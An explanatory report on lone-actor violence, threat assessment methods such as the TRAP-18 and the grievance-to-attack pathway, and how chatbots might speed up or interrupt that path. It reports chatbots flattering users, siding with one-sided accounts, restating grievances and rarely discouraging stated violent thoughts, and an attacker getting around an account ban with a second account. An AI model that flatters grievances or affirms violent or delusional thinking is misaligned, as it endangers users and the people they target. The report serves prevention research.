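# Lone-actor violence: how chatbots could speed up or interrupt the path to an attack

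## Lone-actor violence, threat assessment and chatbots

Lone-actor violence is violence by a person who plans and carries out an attack without direction or material help from a group. Attackers include terrorists with a political cause, school and workplace shooters, and assassins of public figures. Most move towards the attack over weeks, months or years, and threat assessment practitioners try to notice and interrupt that process. They now have a new kind of evidence to consider, which is people's conversations with AI chatbots such as ChatGPT. Mother Jones, an American magazine, reported in April 2026 that chatbot use had figured in an explosion outside a Las Vegas hotel, a shooting at Florida State University and a stabbing at a Finnish school, all in the first half of 2025. Such attacks are still few, but practitioners told the magazine that threat cases involving chatbots, most of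 which never become public, are increasing.

### Who counts as a lone actor

Researchers have never agreed on a definition of a lone actor. In January 2015, academics and security professionals spent two days in The Hague trying to write one for a European database, and Bakker and de Roy van Zuijdewijn (2015) recorded their disagreements in *Lone-Actor Terrorism*. Some wanted to include pairs and trios who plot together. Some thought an ideology was essential, while others wanted to include school shooters, since a few of them seem to act on a view of society as well as a personal grudge. The resulting working definition was broad. It covers a single perpetrator or small cell that decides to act without direction from anyone else, although others may inspire the decision. The perpetrator or cell must also have more than purely personal or material reasons and hope to influence a wider audience.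 Other projects used different definitions, and *Patterns of Lone Attackers* notes that the differences make it hard to pool their data.

This report defines a lone actor as one person, with or without an ideology. It excludes pairs because two plotters put pressure on each other and one may lead while the other follows. It includes people without an ideology partly because of research suggesting that lone-actor terrorists and mass murderers may belong in a single category of people whose violence grows out of a grievance. *Disaggregating Lone-actor Grievance-fuelled Violence* (Clemmow, Gill and colleagues, 2020) starts from that research. Also, someone reading a chatbot conversation for signs of danger may be unable to tell whether the user's anger is political, and it would make little difference to the people at risk.

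An attacker whom an online community cheers on still counts as a lone actor, provided that no group gives the orders or supplies the means. In *End of the Lone Wolf*, Schuurman, Lindekilde and colleagues (2017) studied 125 cases of lone-actor extremism in Western Europe and North America between 1978 and 2015, and found that 78 percent of the attackers had received outside encouragement or justification for violence. Excluding them would leave only about a fifth of the cases. In just under a third of the cases, other people had given concrete help, from advice and materials to a safe house afterwards. Where that help came from a group, the case falls outside the definition. Schuurman and colleagues conclude that loneness is a matter of degree and that truly isolated attackers are anomalies. A chatbot can also provide encouragement and practical advice, and an attacker who got both from software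 would still have acted alone on any of these definitions.

### Planned and impulsive violence

Targeted violence is planned violence against a chosen person, group or place, rather than a sudden outburst. Early usage was looser. *Threat Assessment* (Fein, Vossekuil and Holden, 1995), which introduced the approach to American police, applied the term to any situation in which an identifiable person may threaten a particular individual or group, and included violence that might be opportunistic. The stricter definition is more useful here because planning takes time and leaves traces.

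It also matches a distinction from psychology. Affective violence is a reaction to a perceived threat, with anger or fear and intense bodily arousal, and it ends within seconds or minutes. Predatory violence is purposeful and calm, and the preparation can last for years. The distinction began with experiments on cats. A threatened cat arches its back and hisses, while a hunting cat stays low and makes no sound. *Affective and predatory violence* (Meloy, 2025) gives ten criteria for telling the two apart in humans, including the presence of a perceived threat, the time span and whether the person postures in public beforehand. J. Reid Meloy, the forensic psychologist who devised the criteria, treats the two modes as clusters rather than strict categories and concedes that brain-imaging research on them is very limited. The behavioural evidence is stronger. FBI research that Meloy cites found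 that 62 percent of a sample of active shooters had spent between one month and two years planning. Planning for that long can involve hundreds of chatbot conversations, whereas an outburst leaves little time for a chatbot to influence what happens.

This distinction helps sort two more borderline cases. The first is the stalker who kills a former partner. The Hague definition would probably exclude him, since his motive is personal and he has no audience in mind. Threat assessors have counted such cases from the start, and *Protective Intelligence and Threat Assessment Investigations* (Fein and Vossekuil, 2000) lists stalking and domestic violence among the crimes that involve planned attacks on intentionally selected targets. He belongs here if he planned the killing, but not if he killed in the heat of a quarrel, since that is affective violence, as most domestic violence is according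 to Meloy. The stalker is included because a chatbot could affect him much as it could affect a would-be assassin. Mother Jones describes a Pittsburgh man who pleaded guilty to stalking and violently threatening 11 women and who, according to court documents, had relied on ChatGPT as a "therapist" to justify his thinking.

The second case is the man who kills his family because of a delusion. The test doesn't depend on sanity, since a psychotic person can commit either kind of violence. Meloy points out that someone may plan rationally around an irrational belief. The delusion can even keep him committed when anxiety would otherwise have weakened his resolve. A delusional killer therefore counts only if he prepared the attack rather than lashing out in terror. In August 2025 a Connecticut man killed his 83-year-old mother and then himself, and a lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT had fed his belief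 that she had tried to poison him. The allegations Mother Jones reports concern his beliefs rather than his preparation, so the case is better evidence about delusion than about targeted violence.

### Making a threat and posing one

People who plan attacks seldom warn their targets. Fein and colleagues write that some people who make threats go on to pose a threat, many do not, and some people who pose a threat never make one.

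In *Assassination in the United States*, a study for the US Secret Service, Fein and Vossekuil (1999) examined all 83 people known to have attacked, or come close to attacking, a prominent public figure in the country since 1949. Sixty-seven of them acted alone. None of the 43 who completed an attack had directly threatened the target beforehand, and fewer than a tenth of the 83 had directly threatened the target or told the police. Yet two-thirds had said things to relatives, friends or colleagues, or written things in journals, that suggested they were considering an attack. The study also found no single profile. The 83 were between 16 and 73 years old, almost half had been to college, and few had arrests for violent crime.

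These figures need some care. Police may have stopped many people because they made threats, as Fein and Vossekuil acknowledge in their guide, and those people would not have entered the study. The pattern may also hold only for public figures. Bulling and Scalora (2013), in *Threat Assessment Glossary*, describe what practitioners call the intimacy effect, in which a threat is more likely to end in violence the closer the relationship between the two people is, or the closer the threatener imagines it to be. The same glossary calls people who intend violence "hunters" and those who only threaten it "howlers". A threat about a senator typed into a chatbot may need to be read differently from one about a former wife.

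### What threat assessors do

Threat assessment is the practice of identifying people who may be moving towards targeted violence, judging the danger and managing it. Under the definition in NCITE's *A directory of threat assessment models* (2024), this work begins when someone shows a warning behaviour, meaning a pattern of conduct that suggests rising risk.

An assessor draws on as many sources as possible. Fein and colleagues list interviews with the person, the person's own letters, journals and books, accounts from relatives, co-workers and landlords, and records from police, courts and mental health services. The assessor first asks whether any of this is consistent with preparation for an attack, and then whether the person seems to be moving towards or away from one. Deciding whether to interview the person is also a judgment call, because a visit from an investigator may persuade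 a stalker to stop but may also convince a suicidal one that time is running out.

Most assessors now use structured professional judgment. They go through a fixed list of factors drawn from research, but they must weigh the factors themselves rather than combine them into a score by formula, as an actuarial tool would (Acklin, Topping and colleagues, *Pioneering Artificial Intelligence Integration Into Forensic Risk Assessment*). The TRAP-18, Meloy's checklist of 18 indicators for lone-actor terrorism, is an instrument of this type. CREST's *Violent extremism* recommends the approach, and there is decent evidence that it improves on intuition. *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack* (Amman, Kupper and Meloy, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 31 studies and 45,673 risk judgments in which structured judgments outperformed unstructured ones. The result does not show that either kind of judgment can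 identify a future attacker.

Threat assessors mostly do not claim that they can predict who will attack. Allely (2022), in a review of *The International Handbook of Threat Assessment*, writes that accurate prediction for an individual is probably impossible, largely because attacks are so rare, but that prevention is possible. The FBI's National Center for the Analysis of Violent Crime reached a similar view in *Lone Offender*, its review of 52 lone-offender attacks. Assessors try to prevent violence by managing the case, which may involve treatment, help from relatives, better security for the target or prosecution for stalking. The aim is to make violence look less like a solution, which is worth doing whether or not the person would ever have attacked. Success is hard to demonstrate, because when a case ends without an attack, no one can tell whether there would have been one otherwise.

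Threat assessors have to keep a case open for as long as the person's circumstances can change. Bulling and Scalora describe how losing one stabilising tie, such as a job, can lead to the loss of the others. CNA's *BTAM Lessons Learned From Incidents of Violence* (2026) reports several incidents in which assessors had found no violent threat months before the attack and did not repeat the assessment when new concerns arose.

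### The trouble with hindsight

Most of what the field knows comes from studies that collect cases of people who attacked, search their lives for what came before, and count how often each factor appears. These studies lack a comparison group. In the Secret Service study, more than half of the subjects had gone through a major life stress, such as a bereavement or a lost job, in the preceding year. It is impossible to tell whether that figure is high without knowing how many ordinary people go through the same in any given year.

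*The Base Rate Study* (Clemmow, Schumann and colleagues, 2020) compared 125 lone-actor terrorists with 2,108 members of the public, who answered survey questions based on the codebook used for the terrorists. An earlier review of research on violent extremism had found only six studies with a control group. Members of the public reported situational stresses more often than researchers recorded them for the terrorists. The terrorists more often showed exposure to extremism and a morality that supported crime or violence, while the public more often had protective factors. No single factor predicted violent extremism. The comparison is rough because members of the public described their own lives, while researchers coded the terrorists' lives from outside and may well have missed private troubles. Even so, the results are a reason to be wary of any list of warning signs based on attackers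 alone.

Retrospective studies can also use evidence that nobody had at the time. Amman and colleagues applied the TRAP-18 to the man who killed 11 people at a Pittsburgh synagogue in 2018 and found 72 percent of the indicators present, though no one had flagged him as a possible threat before the attack. Much of their material came from court records. The three researchers, including Meloy himself, say that such an analysis is quite different from working a live case and that the instrument still needs truly prospective studies.

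Chatbot cases have the same weakness, perhaps in a worse form. A chat log usually becomes public because its author has attacked someone, and by then its questions look sinister. The logs of people who asked similar questions and harmed nobody stay private.

### The parts of a chatbot service

To the user a chatbot looks like a single thing. Several separate processes lie behind it, and they can fail separately.

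The first component is the language model, which produces the reply. Companies train it to refuse some requests and to steer people in distress towards help. The model keeps no record of the conversation, so the service sends it the conversation so far with each new message. Some services also add notes or passages from earlier conversations, a feature usually called memory. With memory, a user can return to a grievance a week later without explaining it again. Memory could also help with safety. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, describes its own safety arrangements in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). It says that a message may look harmless alone while the pattern within or across conversations suggests something worse.

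Chatbot companies also run automated classifiers, programs that sort text into categories and flag whatever may break the rules. People could not review every conversation, as ChatGPT alone was handling more than 2.5 billion queries a day by April 2026. Trained human reviewers read flagged conversations or accounts in context, then dismiss the flag, act on it or pass it up for deeper investigation. Because flagging is separate from the model's reply, reviewers may never see a request the model refused, and a classifier can flag a conversation in which the model answered everything.

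The usual sanction is a ban. OpenAI says that it disables the account, bans the user's other accounts, tries to stop new ones and hears appeals, and that in rarer cases it notifies the police. A ban cuts off access to the chatbot but does not otherwise change the person's situation. One experienced assessor told Mother Jones that people often work around bans and carry on. OpenAI had banned the Tumbler Ridge school attacker's first account but found a second only after the shooting. A company reviewer sees what the user typed but, unlike a threat assessor, generally cannot talk to the family, look up a police record or check again in three months.

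People who see a menacing post on social media can report it, but normally no one outside the company sees a user's chatbot conversation unless the user shares it or the company discloses it, voluntarily or because the law requires it. Even parents who link their ChatGPT account to their teenager's cannot read the teenager's conversations, although OpenAI may notify them if it detects signs of acute distress.

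Even OpenAI may see very little of what people write to ChatGPT through business accounts. More than 9 million people used such accounts by April 2026, and the terms largely restrict OpenAI's access to their conversations. The company reserves the right to monitor them for safety, but it is unclear whether it does. One unnamed industry source told Mother Jones that the area is often "just a total blind spot". A blind spot there would be worrying, because an assessor who described half a dozen recent threat cases involving chatbots said most of them concerned possible violence in corporate workplaces.

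What follows is about how a chatbot affects a user who may be moving towards violence, and what it reveals about that user to someone who could step in.

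## The pathway from grievance to attack

Threat assessors usually describe the movement towards an attack as a pathway, a sequence of stages from grievance to violence. The best-known version, by the American threat management specialists Frederick Calhoun and Stephen Weston, has six stages: grievance, ideation, research and planning, preparation, breach and attack. Other versions are shorter. The four-step one in the Texas School Safety Center's *School Behavioral Threat Assessment Toolkit* starts with ideation and has no separate breach stage.

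### The six stages in an invented case

Martin, an invented 44-year-old laboratory technician, loses his job after a colleague reports him for falsifying a test result, and a guard walks him out past his co-workers. He insists that the colleague lied, and he blames the director who believed her. This grievance is the motive for what follows. It has all four parts listed in a guide to the TRAP-18 printed by Acklin and colleagues: a loss, humiliation, anger and a particular person to blame.

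Over the next few months he sometimes imagines hurting the director. Many people have passing thoughts of violence when they feel wronged, as the Texas School Safety Center points out, and most do nothing about them. Martin reaches ideation, as Calhoun and Weston use the term, only when he decides that violence is justified and that nothing else will work.

In the research and planning stage, he moves from the idea to working out how he would carry it out. During preparation, he obtains what the plan requires. The operation itself starts with the breach, when he gets past whatever protects the director on the chosen day, which may be a guard at a gate or only an unlocked door. The attack follows, perhaps within seconds.

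The first four stages take Martin fourteen months, and the last two take a few minutes. He might have turned back at any point in those months if he had found another job, for example, or if his sister had persuaded him to see a doctor. Most of the good or harm a chatbot could do would also have to happen then.

### Eight warning behaviours

Much of this happens out of sight, so assessors look for changes that other people can notice. In *The role of warning behaviors in threat assessment* (2012), Meloy, Hoffmann and colleagues proposed eight warning behaviours, which they describe as acute changes that require a response even if nobody has yet identified the target. One of the eight is also called "pathway", but it covers only research, planning, preparation and the attack, not grievance or ideation.

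| Warning behaviour | Definition | In Martin's case |
|---|---|---|
| Pathway | Researching, planning, preparing or carrying out an attack | He starts to plan in earnest |
| Fixation | An increasingly pathological preoccupation with a person or cause, with decline in the rest of life | He talks about little but the director and stops looking for work |
| Identification | Seeing oneself as a warrior, an agent of a cause or the successor of an earlier attacker | He calls himself a soldier for wronged employees |
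| Novel aggression | A first act of violence, unrelated to the planned attack, that may test the person's capacity for it | He punches a stranger, having never hit anyone before |
| Energy burst | More frequent or more varied activity related to the target, usually in the last days or weeks | He makes several unexplained trips in one week |
| Leakage | Communicating to a third party an intent to harm a target | He tells his sister that he is going to make the director pay |
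| Last resort | Seeing violence as the only option left and the time as now | He loses his appeal against dismissal and gives away his dog |
| Directly communicated threat | Threatening the target, or telling the police, beforehand | None |

Martin, like most attackers, never threatens his target. Blue Line, a Canadian police magazine, reports that fewer than 20 percent of attackers do, but it still advises police to investigate every direct threat.

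*Summary of Proximal & Distal Warning Behaviors* (Deisinger, 2021) notes that an energy burst can be hard to recognise because each activity may look innocuous on its own. The guide printed by Acklin and colleagues adds that social media activity usually falls during this period, because the person is hiding his communications or is too busy. If chatbot use also falls, a company would see the least activity from a user when the danger was greatest.

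### What the TRAP-18 adds

The TRAP-18 uses these eight behaviours as its proximal indicators and adds ten distal characteristics, which usually develop earlier and more slowly. Three concern the person's beliefs and thinking: a personal grievance joined to moral outrage over the suffering of some group, an ideology that justifies violence, and a change towards rigid thinking and contempt for opponents. Three are failures: a thwarted career, an inability to form lasting sexual relationships, and an attempt to join an extremist group that ended when either the person or the group rejected the other. The remaining four are mental disorder, a history of planned criminal violence, creativity in devising the attack, and dependence on a virtual community.

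That last item, which predates chatbots, covers using the internet for interaction that reinforces beliefs and for learning that helps with planning. A chatbot can provide both, though it isn't a community.

The difference between the two lists resembles the one that the National Institute of Justice's *Risk Factors and Indicators Associated With Radicalization to Terrorism* draws between risk factors and indicators. A risk factor makes an outcome more likely, and an indicator helps show whether it is already happening. Losing a career is at most a risk factor for violence, whereas planning an attack is evidence that one may be coming.

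Assessors monitor and regularly review a case that shows only distal characteristics, but even one warning behaviour calls for active management. *Preventing single actor extremist attacks* (Collins and Goodwill, 2020) compares the two levels to a storm watch and a storm warning. Active management adds measures such as safety plans for a home or workplace to the usual interviews and record checks, according to Allely and Wicks (2022) in *The Feasibility and Utility of the Terrorist Radicalization Assessment Protocol (TRAP-18)*.

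There is less evidence that the instrument works than its wide use might suggest. One basic test is whether two trained people who read the same file reach the same answers. In a 2015 study of terrorists in Europe they mostly did, with an average agreement of 0.895 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. A 2023 study used a different measure and found values of only 0.20 to 0.63. Acklin and colleagues, who report both results, think some of the distal items need clearer wording.

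Allely and Wicks searched for every study of the TRAP-18 up to November 2021 and found 17. All of them applied it to past events, so they don't show whether it helps in live cases. Six were case studies of individual attackers, who had shown between five and seven of the eight warning behaviours. The studies' independence is also a concern, because Meloy earns income from the instrument and is an author of at least nine of them.

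### How long there is to intervene

The time available to intervene depends on how long people spend planning and preparing an attack. The usual sources on how attackers behave beforehand are three collections of cases, which differ in whom they include.

In the first of these studies, published in 2014, Paul Gill, John Horgan and Paige Deckert used open sources such as press reports to code the lives of 119 lone-actor terrorists in the United States and Europe. Their sample includes pairs and some people with links to a group, who would not count as lone actors under a strict definition. They found no common profile, but the attacks were rarely sudden. In 82 percent of cases, other people had known about the attacker's grievance.

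The FBI's 2018 study of active shooters drew on police files instead. It covers 63 people who carried out shootings in the United States between 2000 and 2013, whatever their motive. Seventy-seven percent had spent a week or longer planning, and 46 percent had spent a week or longer preparing, meaning obtaining the means for the attack. Both figures leave out shooters whose timing the investigators couldn't establish. They are also probably underestimates, because investigators can date only the planning that left some trace. More of the shooters spent at least a week planning than preparing, so someone who waits for signs of preparation may have only days to respond, whereas signs of planning often allow weeks or months.

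The third collection, the FBI's *Lone Offender* (2019), covers 52 people who attacked in the United States between 1972 and 2015. It is closer to Gill's sample because it is limited to people with an ideological motive. Some of the attacks happened before the web existed, so the collection is a better guide to how people plan violence than to how they use technology while planning.

The timing varies widely from one attack to another. The man who drove a truck into a Bastille Day crowd in Nice in 2016 had been planning for up to a year. The man who attacked a Berlin Christmas market that December had first scouted it less than four weeks earlier, and returned six times.

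Meloy describes in Justice Trends a study with University College London that established the order in which the TRAP-18 indicators appeared in 125 lone-actor terrorists. Fixation typically came before identification. The guide printed by Acklin and colleagues tells assessors to watch for this shift from constantly thinking about a cause to seeing oneself as its soldier. The order suggests that a user's early conversations with a chatbot would be about a person or a wrong, and that talk of missions and warriors would come later. The study can't show how many other people stop at fixation.

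### Which signs separate attackers from others

*Warning Behaviors of Explicit Threateners* (Almond, Zamany and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2019 study by Meloy and others that compared terrorist attackers with nonviolent people who were also a national security concern. Four of the eight warning behaviours were more common among the attackers: pathway, identification, energy burst and last resort. Direct threats were less common among them. Fixation, leakage and novel aggression did not distinguish the two groups.

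Fixation may have failed to distinguish the two groups because of who was in the comparison group. People become a security concern largely by being preoccupied with a cause, so both groups would show plenty of fixation. But in a small German study described in Meloy (2012), fixation, pathway, identification, novel aggression and last resort were all much more common among school shooters than among pupils who had threatened a shooting with no intention of carrying one out. Whether a sign is informative therefore depends on who is being compared, and a chatbot's users don't resemble the people in either study.

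Pathway behaviour separates attackers from others in every comparison here, partly because carrying out an attack counts as pathway behaviour, so every attacker has shown it by the end. Comparisons made after the fact don't show how early someone could have seen it, which would be more useful to know.

Timing may also explain some of the other differences. Last resort and energy burst belong to the final phase. If police or family intervened early, the person may never have reached that phase, and would have entered the study as a nonattacker with few late signs.

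In two later comparisons, pathway and last resort were associated with violence, but the results for energy burst and novel aggression conflicted. A German study compared Islamist attackers with people convicted of nonviolent offences such as spreading propaganda, financing terrorism or travelling to join a terrorist organisation. Allely and Wicks report that the attackers more often showed all four behaviours. In a study of American sovereign citizens, who reject the government's authority over them, energy burst and novel aggression were associated with less violence.

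Almond and colleagues tested the eight behaviours outside terrorism. Through an online marketplace for small paid tasks, they recruited 257 people, nearly all American, who admitted threatening someone between 2015 and 2020. Of these, 133 said they had gone on to commit or attempt violence, and 124 said they had not. The violent group reported an average of 5.3 warning behaviours, compared with 2.1 in the other group. Pathway behaviour was reported by 91 people in the violent group and 23 in the other. Fixation differed less between the groups, with 89 people reporting it in the violent group and 38 in the other. In a statistical model that included all eight behaviours, only pathway, energy burst and novel aggression improved the prediction, and each was associated with roughly three or four times the odds of violence.

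This is the largest of these comparisons, but it is only loosely about targeted violence because it counted everything from homicide to pushing and spitting as violence. Participants also described their own past behaviour, and someone who hit a person he had threatened may remember the attack as planned even if it was not. Even the nonviolent participants reported an average of two signs that count as grounds for active management under the TRAP-18.

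### Objections to the stages

Few people in the field think everyone goes through the stages in order. ASIS International's *What is the Pathway to Violence?*, a summary for security managers, says that the pathway isn't necessarily linear and that people can move along it quickly. Someone may own a weapon long before having a grievance, or drop a plan and return to it after a new humiliation. A grievance may not be visible at all. The FBI's study of active shooters identified one in only 79 percent of its cases.

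*Seeing through Troubled Water* (Bastiaens, van Prooijen and Jelicic, 2025) makes the more serious objection that extreme opinion and violent action are separate processes, and that prevention programmes go wrong by treating the first as a step towards the second. Its best evidence comes from interviews with 129 former radicals and extremists from twelve countries, 30 of whom had used violence. Of those 30, 87 percent had supported violence, compared with 76 percent of those who never used it. Grievances were slightly less common among those who had used violence (73 percent) than among those who had not (81 percent). Neither grievance nor support for violence would have helped much in telling the two groups apart.

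Several theorists have tried to separate belief from action in their models. Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko describe two pyramids, one of opinion and one of action. A person can be near the top of one and the bottom of the other, and can skip levels in either. A later model by James Khalil and colleagues plots attitudes on one axis and involvement in violence on the other, so an assessor can track changes in both over time. Another researcher used that chart in interviews with convicted terrorists and found that their beliefs and actions had developed independently. Group processes, opportunities and rewards had driven their actions more than the strength of their beliefs had.

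Bastiaens and colleagues use the Nice attacker as their central example. He had been planning for months before he returned to practising Islam, and he showed signs of religious radicalisation only about two weeks before the attack. An observer looking for extremist belief would have missed most of the period in which someone could have stopped him. His case is evidence against theories in which ideology comes first, but it is weaker evidence against Calhoun and Weston's version, which requires only that the person come to see violence as justified, for whatever reason.

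The same starting point can also lead to many outcomes (multifinality), and the same outcome can have many starting points (equifinality). Two technicians may lose their jobs in the same way, and one sues while the other drinks. Clemmow and colleagues examined 68 lone-actor terrorists and 115 mass murderers and found several distinct profiles rather than a single route. The pathway model has one sequence of stages, and it can accommodate all of these profiles only because it explains very little about what moves a person from each stage to the next.

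These objections are strongest against the first two stages. Bastiaens and colleagues themselves recommend looking for signs that someone is preparing an attack, since nearly every planned attack requires preparation and few harmless people show such signs, and they consider the TRAP-18 promising for that reason. Their argument implies that a chatbot might talk a user out of an extreme opinion without making him any less dangerous. It could also make him more dangerous by helping with a plan, even if it never discussed ideology with him.

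Defenders of the TRAP-18 reply that critics have mistaken its purpose, which is to help assessors organise what they have observed, identify what is still unknown and decide which case needs attention first. Like most threat assessors, Allely and Wicks don't claim to predict attacks, and MHS, which sells the instrument, tells users not to add up the indicators.

That is a reasonable defence of how assessors use the model, because someone has already reported the person to them, and they can find out more and correct a wrong first impression. It is less convincing when the model is used to decide who gets attention. Allely and Wicks concede that the rule about a single warning behaviour is in effect a crude scoring system, and that researchers could test it as one. A company that searched millions of conversations for the same signs would be making a forecast about each user it flagged, even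 if it called the procedure something else.

The stages are still useful for sorting the ways a chatbot might matter. The possibilities in this table are hypotheses, and some have much better evidence than others.

| Stage | How a chatbot might amplify it | How a chatbot might interrupt it |
|---|---|---|
| Grievance | It agrees with a one-sided account and supplies more reasons to blame someone | It raises other explanations and encourages the user to talk to someone he trusts |
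| Ideation | It treats violence as justified, or plays a companion who admires the idea | It rejects violence plainly and asks what has brought the user to this point |
| Research and planning | It answers questions that would otherwise have cost the user time or led to mistakes | It refuses, and the company's systems flag the pattern for human review |
| Preparation | It solves a practical problem or helps to write a final statement | It responds to signs of despair with reasons to wait and a route to crisis help, while reviewers consider a referral |
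| Breach | It steadies a user who is having doubts | It encourages those doubts, though the company has little time left to alert the police |
| Attack | It has almost no role, unless the user consults it during the violence | It has almost no role |

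## Grievance and fixation: what happens when a chatbot agrees

A grievance is a person's belief that someone has wronged him or something he cares about, held with enough anger and blame to become a motive. The belief may be entirely true. Most adults have had a grievance, but very few have hurt anybody over it.

Fixation is rarer because it requires an increasingly pathological preoccupation, along with decline in the rest of the person's life. In their 2012 paper on warning behaviours, Meloy and colleagues told assessors to look for growing repetition, more strident opinions, a more negative view of the target, an angry tone, and any effect on people close to the target. Most of these are changes over time, so a single conversation, however bitter, can't establish fixation.

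### An employee who writes about her manager every night

Elena, a hypothetical accountant, reported her manager for padding his expenses, and he moved her to a worse job. Her account of this is true. For the past two months she has spent an hour every night writing to a chatbot about him.

That isn't enough to call it fixation. She may be preparing a claim for an employment tribunal, or the hour of writing may let her stop thinking about him and sleep. A strong interest can take up just as much time without damaging the rest of a person's life. Elena would be fixated if she dropped her friends, neglected her work and went from calling the manager dishonest to calling him evil. This could happen even if she were right about the expenses. The chatbot's log would record the hour of writing but might contain nothing about her friends.

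Fixation is a pattern of behaviour, and several states of mind can drive it. Meloy and the forensic psychiatrist Tahir Rahman named three in 2021: obsession, delusion and extreme overvalued belief. In psychiatry, an obsession is an unwanted thought that keeps intruding, so Elena would have one if she hated thinking about the manager and tried to stop. The diagnostic manual defines delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". Elena would have one if she were certain that the manager had put a transmitter in her teeth, whatever anyone showed her. Rahman defines an extreme overvalued belief as one that others in the person's group or subculture share. The person relishes and defends it, and it becomes more dominant and harder to challenge. For example, Elena might adopt the conviction, shared on an online forum, that all managers are parasites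 who deserve punishment.

A delusion differs from an overvalued belief partly in whether other people share it, and a chatbot makes that harder to judge. If Elena is the only person who suspects that the manager is having her followed, but a chatbot agrees with her every night, the suspicion may come to feel shared.

### How agreement could deepen fixation

The worry is that a chatbot's agreement could move someone like Elena from a grievance to a fixation. Researchers have some evidence for each part of this process, but none of the studies below follows a user from a grievance to an attack.

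The chatbot has only Elena's account, whereas a colleague might know that the manager had moved three other people in the same week. But people can hear one side of a story and still disagree with the person telling it. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 leading models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. In every case, the forum had voted that the writer was in the wrong, based only on the writer's own account. The models sided with the writer 51 percent of the time on average.

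The model then restates the account more fluently than the user did. Elena writes that the manager smirked when he gave her the news, and the reply describes a pattern of retaliation and humiliation. She now has a better phrase and a motive for the manager that she hadn't supplied, and the next night she may write as though both were established. Moore, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, found this pattern throughout the conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The chatbots summarized what the user had just said in 36.3 percent of their messages and attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5 percent. Often they did both, rephrasing a remark and then extending it.

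Elena may wonder whether the company had planned the reshuffle before she complained. A sycophantic reply might tell her that people who have been mistreated often blame themselves, which would turn her doubt into further evidence against the manager. It might also never raise the manager's side. In an exploratory analysis in a 2025 preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that sycophantic replies mentioned the other person in a conflict less often than non-sycophantic ones did, and were less likely to consider that person's point of view.

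Finally, hours with the chatbot could replace time with people who might have disagreed with her, though the evidence is thinnest here. In the main experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 1,364 Americans either used no AI or discussed personal matters every other day for three weeks with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot. People with the sycophantic chatbot ended up slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions than people with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but they did not spend less time with others. In a separate experiment, a single sycophantic conversation left people feeling that they had already talked the problem through enough, and expecting that a friend or relative would take more effort to understand them. If Elena felt that way,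 she might not ring her sister, even with a free evening. Three weeks of scheduled chats is light use, though, compared with that of the users in Moore's study, some of whom exchanged tens of thousands of messages in a few months.

### Why models agree

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with and flatter its user. Much of it comes from a stage of training in which people compare replies and say which they prefer. The company trains a second model to predict those preferences and adjusts the chatbot towards replies that the second model scores highly. If people tend to prefer agreement, the chatbot becomes more agreeable without anyone intending it. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which reply people preferred.

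Feedback from ordinary users can also make a chatbot more agreeable. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, days after releasing it because it flattered users too heavily. The company later said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy. Elena is more likely to give a thumbs-up to a reply that takes her side.

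People also choose flattery when they have alternatives. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots, and 54.6 percent wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those people were more likely to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one more often said that it gave the most objective advice. Cheng and colleagues conclude that developers have little incentive to reduce sycophancy, since it brings users back. That seems a little too strong, because OpenAI withdrew its update, and companies must also consider lawsuits and their reputations. But commercial pressure still favours a chatbot that is slightly too agreeable over one that customers find cold.

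### Experiments on real quarrels

Cheng and colleagues also tested the effects of such agreement in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dilemma from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either backed them or agreed with the forum's verdict. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model.

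After that one conversation, people who had talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about 25 percent more in the right than the others did. They were also about 10 percent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined dilemmas. Making the reply sound warmer or telling participants that a person had written it didn't change the effects. They held after the researchers controlled for age, personality and attitudes to AI, which suggests that they aren't confined to unusually gullible people.

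These experiments are the best evidence that agreement changes how people see a conflict, but they did not study fixation. The researchers chose fairly low-stakes conflicts to avoid distressing anyone, and they measured intentions immediately afterwards rather than what people went on to do.

The imagined dilemmas also had no group that received no reply, and the non-sycophantic reply took the forum's view that the person was at fault. Some of the gap may therefore come from disagreement making people less sure of themselves, rather than from agreement making them surer. In a further experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one. After a single conversation about a conflict, people who had used the sycophantic chatbot blamed the other person no more than those who had used the neutral one, and were no less able to take that person's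 perspective.

People can feel more justified without blaming someone else more, so the two sets of results are compatible. This distinction matters for targeted violence because a grievance needs a person to blame. The one direct test found no increase in blame, but it covered only one conversation, and Elena has had about sixty.

### The conversations of 19 users

Moore and colleagues studied chatbot use over much longer periods. Between September 2025 and January 2026 they collected chat logs, some directly and some through a support organisation called the Human Line Project, from people who said a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. The 19 usable logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. The team, which included a psychiatrist, read samples and drew up 28 codes, or labels for things a user or chatbot might do, such as endorsing a delusion or discouraging violence.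 A language model then applied the codes to every message. Because its labels contained errors, two of the researchers checked by hand every message it had marked as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts.

The researchers confirmed 82 messages in which a user expressed violent thoughts about other people, or about one in 2,600 user messages. The chatbot acknowledged the feelings behind the thoughts in 59.6 percent of these cases, which can be good practice, since therapists do the same. It discouraged violence in only 16.7 percent.

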